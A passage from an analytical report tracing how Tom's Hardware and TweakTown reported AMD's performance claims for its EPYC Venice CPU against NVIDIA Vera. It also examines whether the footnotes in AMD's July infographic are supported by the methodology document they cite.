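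When AMD released its white paper in September, Tom's Hardware announced the "first official benchmarks" for Venice, as it had in June. It wrote that AMD's high-level claim had not changed, which is true of the 20 percent per-core lead from July. The article's headline described the 256-core chip as "more than twice as fast" as Vera and did not mention the earlier 3.3x figure.

TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) puts Venice ahead of Vera "by up to 3.4 times" in its full headline but gives 2.24 times in its summary. The higher figure matches AMD's largest lead over Intel in July, and if it came from there, the headline is wrong. But TweakTown tagged the article with GCC 16.1, the compiler Phoronix had used on Vera in May, so the white paper may contain a single test in which Venice beat Vera by that much. Either way, the figure is unrelated to the rack model,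 although readers who remembered 3.3x from June could take it as confirmation.

AMD did not repeat the number in its July infographic, but it kept the model behind it. Four footnotes cite the June calculation or its methodology document. They are attached to the estimated SPECrate score for Vera and to AMD's claims that it has the best server CPUs, the most agents per dollar and the most agents per rack. The methodology contains no SPECrate score for Vera and no prices, so it does not support the SPECrate estimate or the per-dollar claim.
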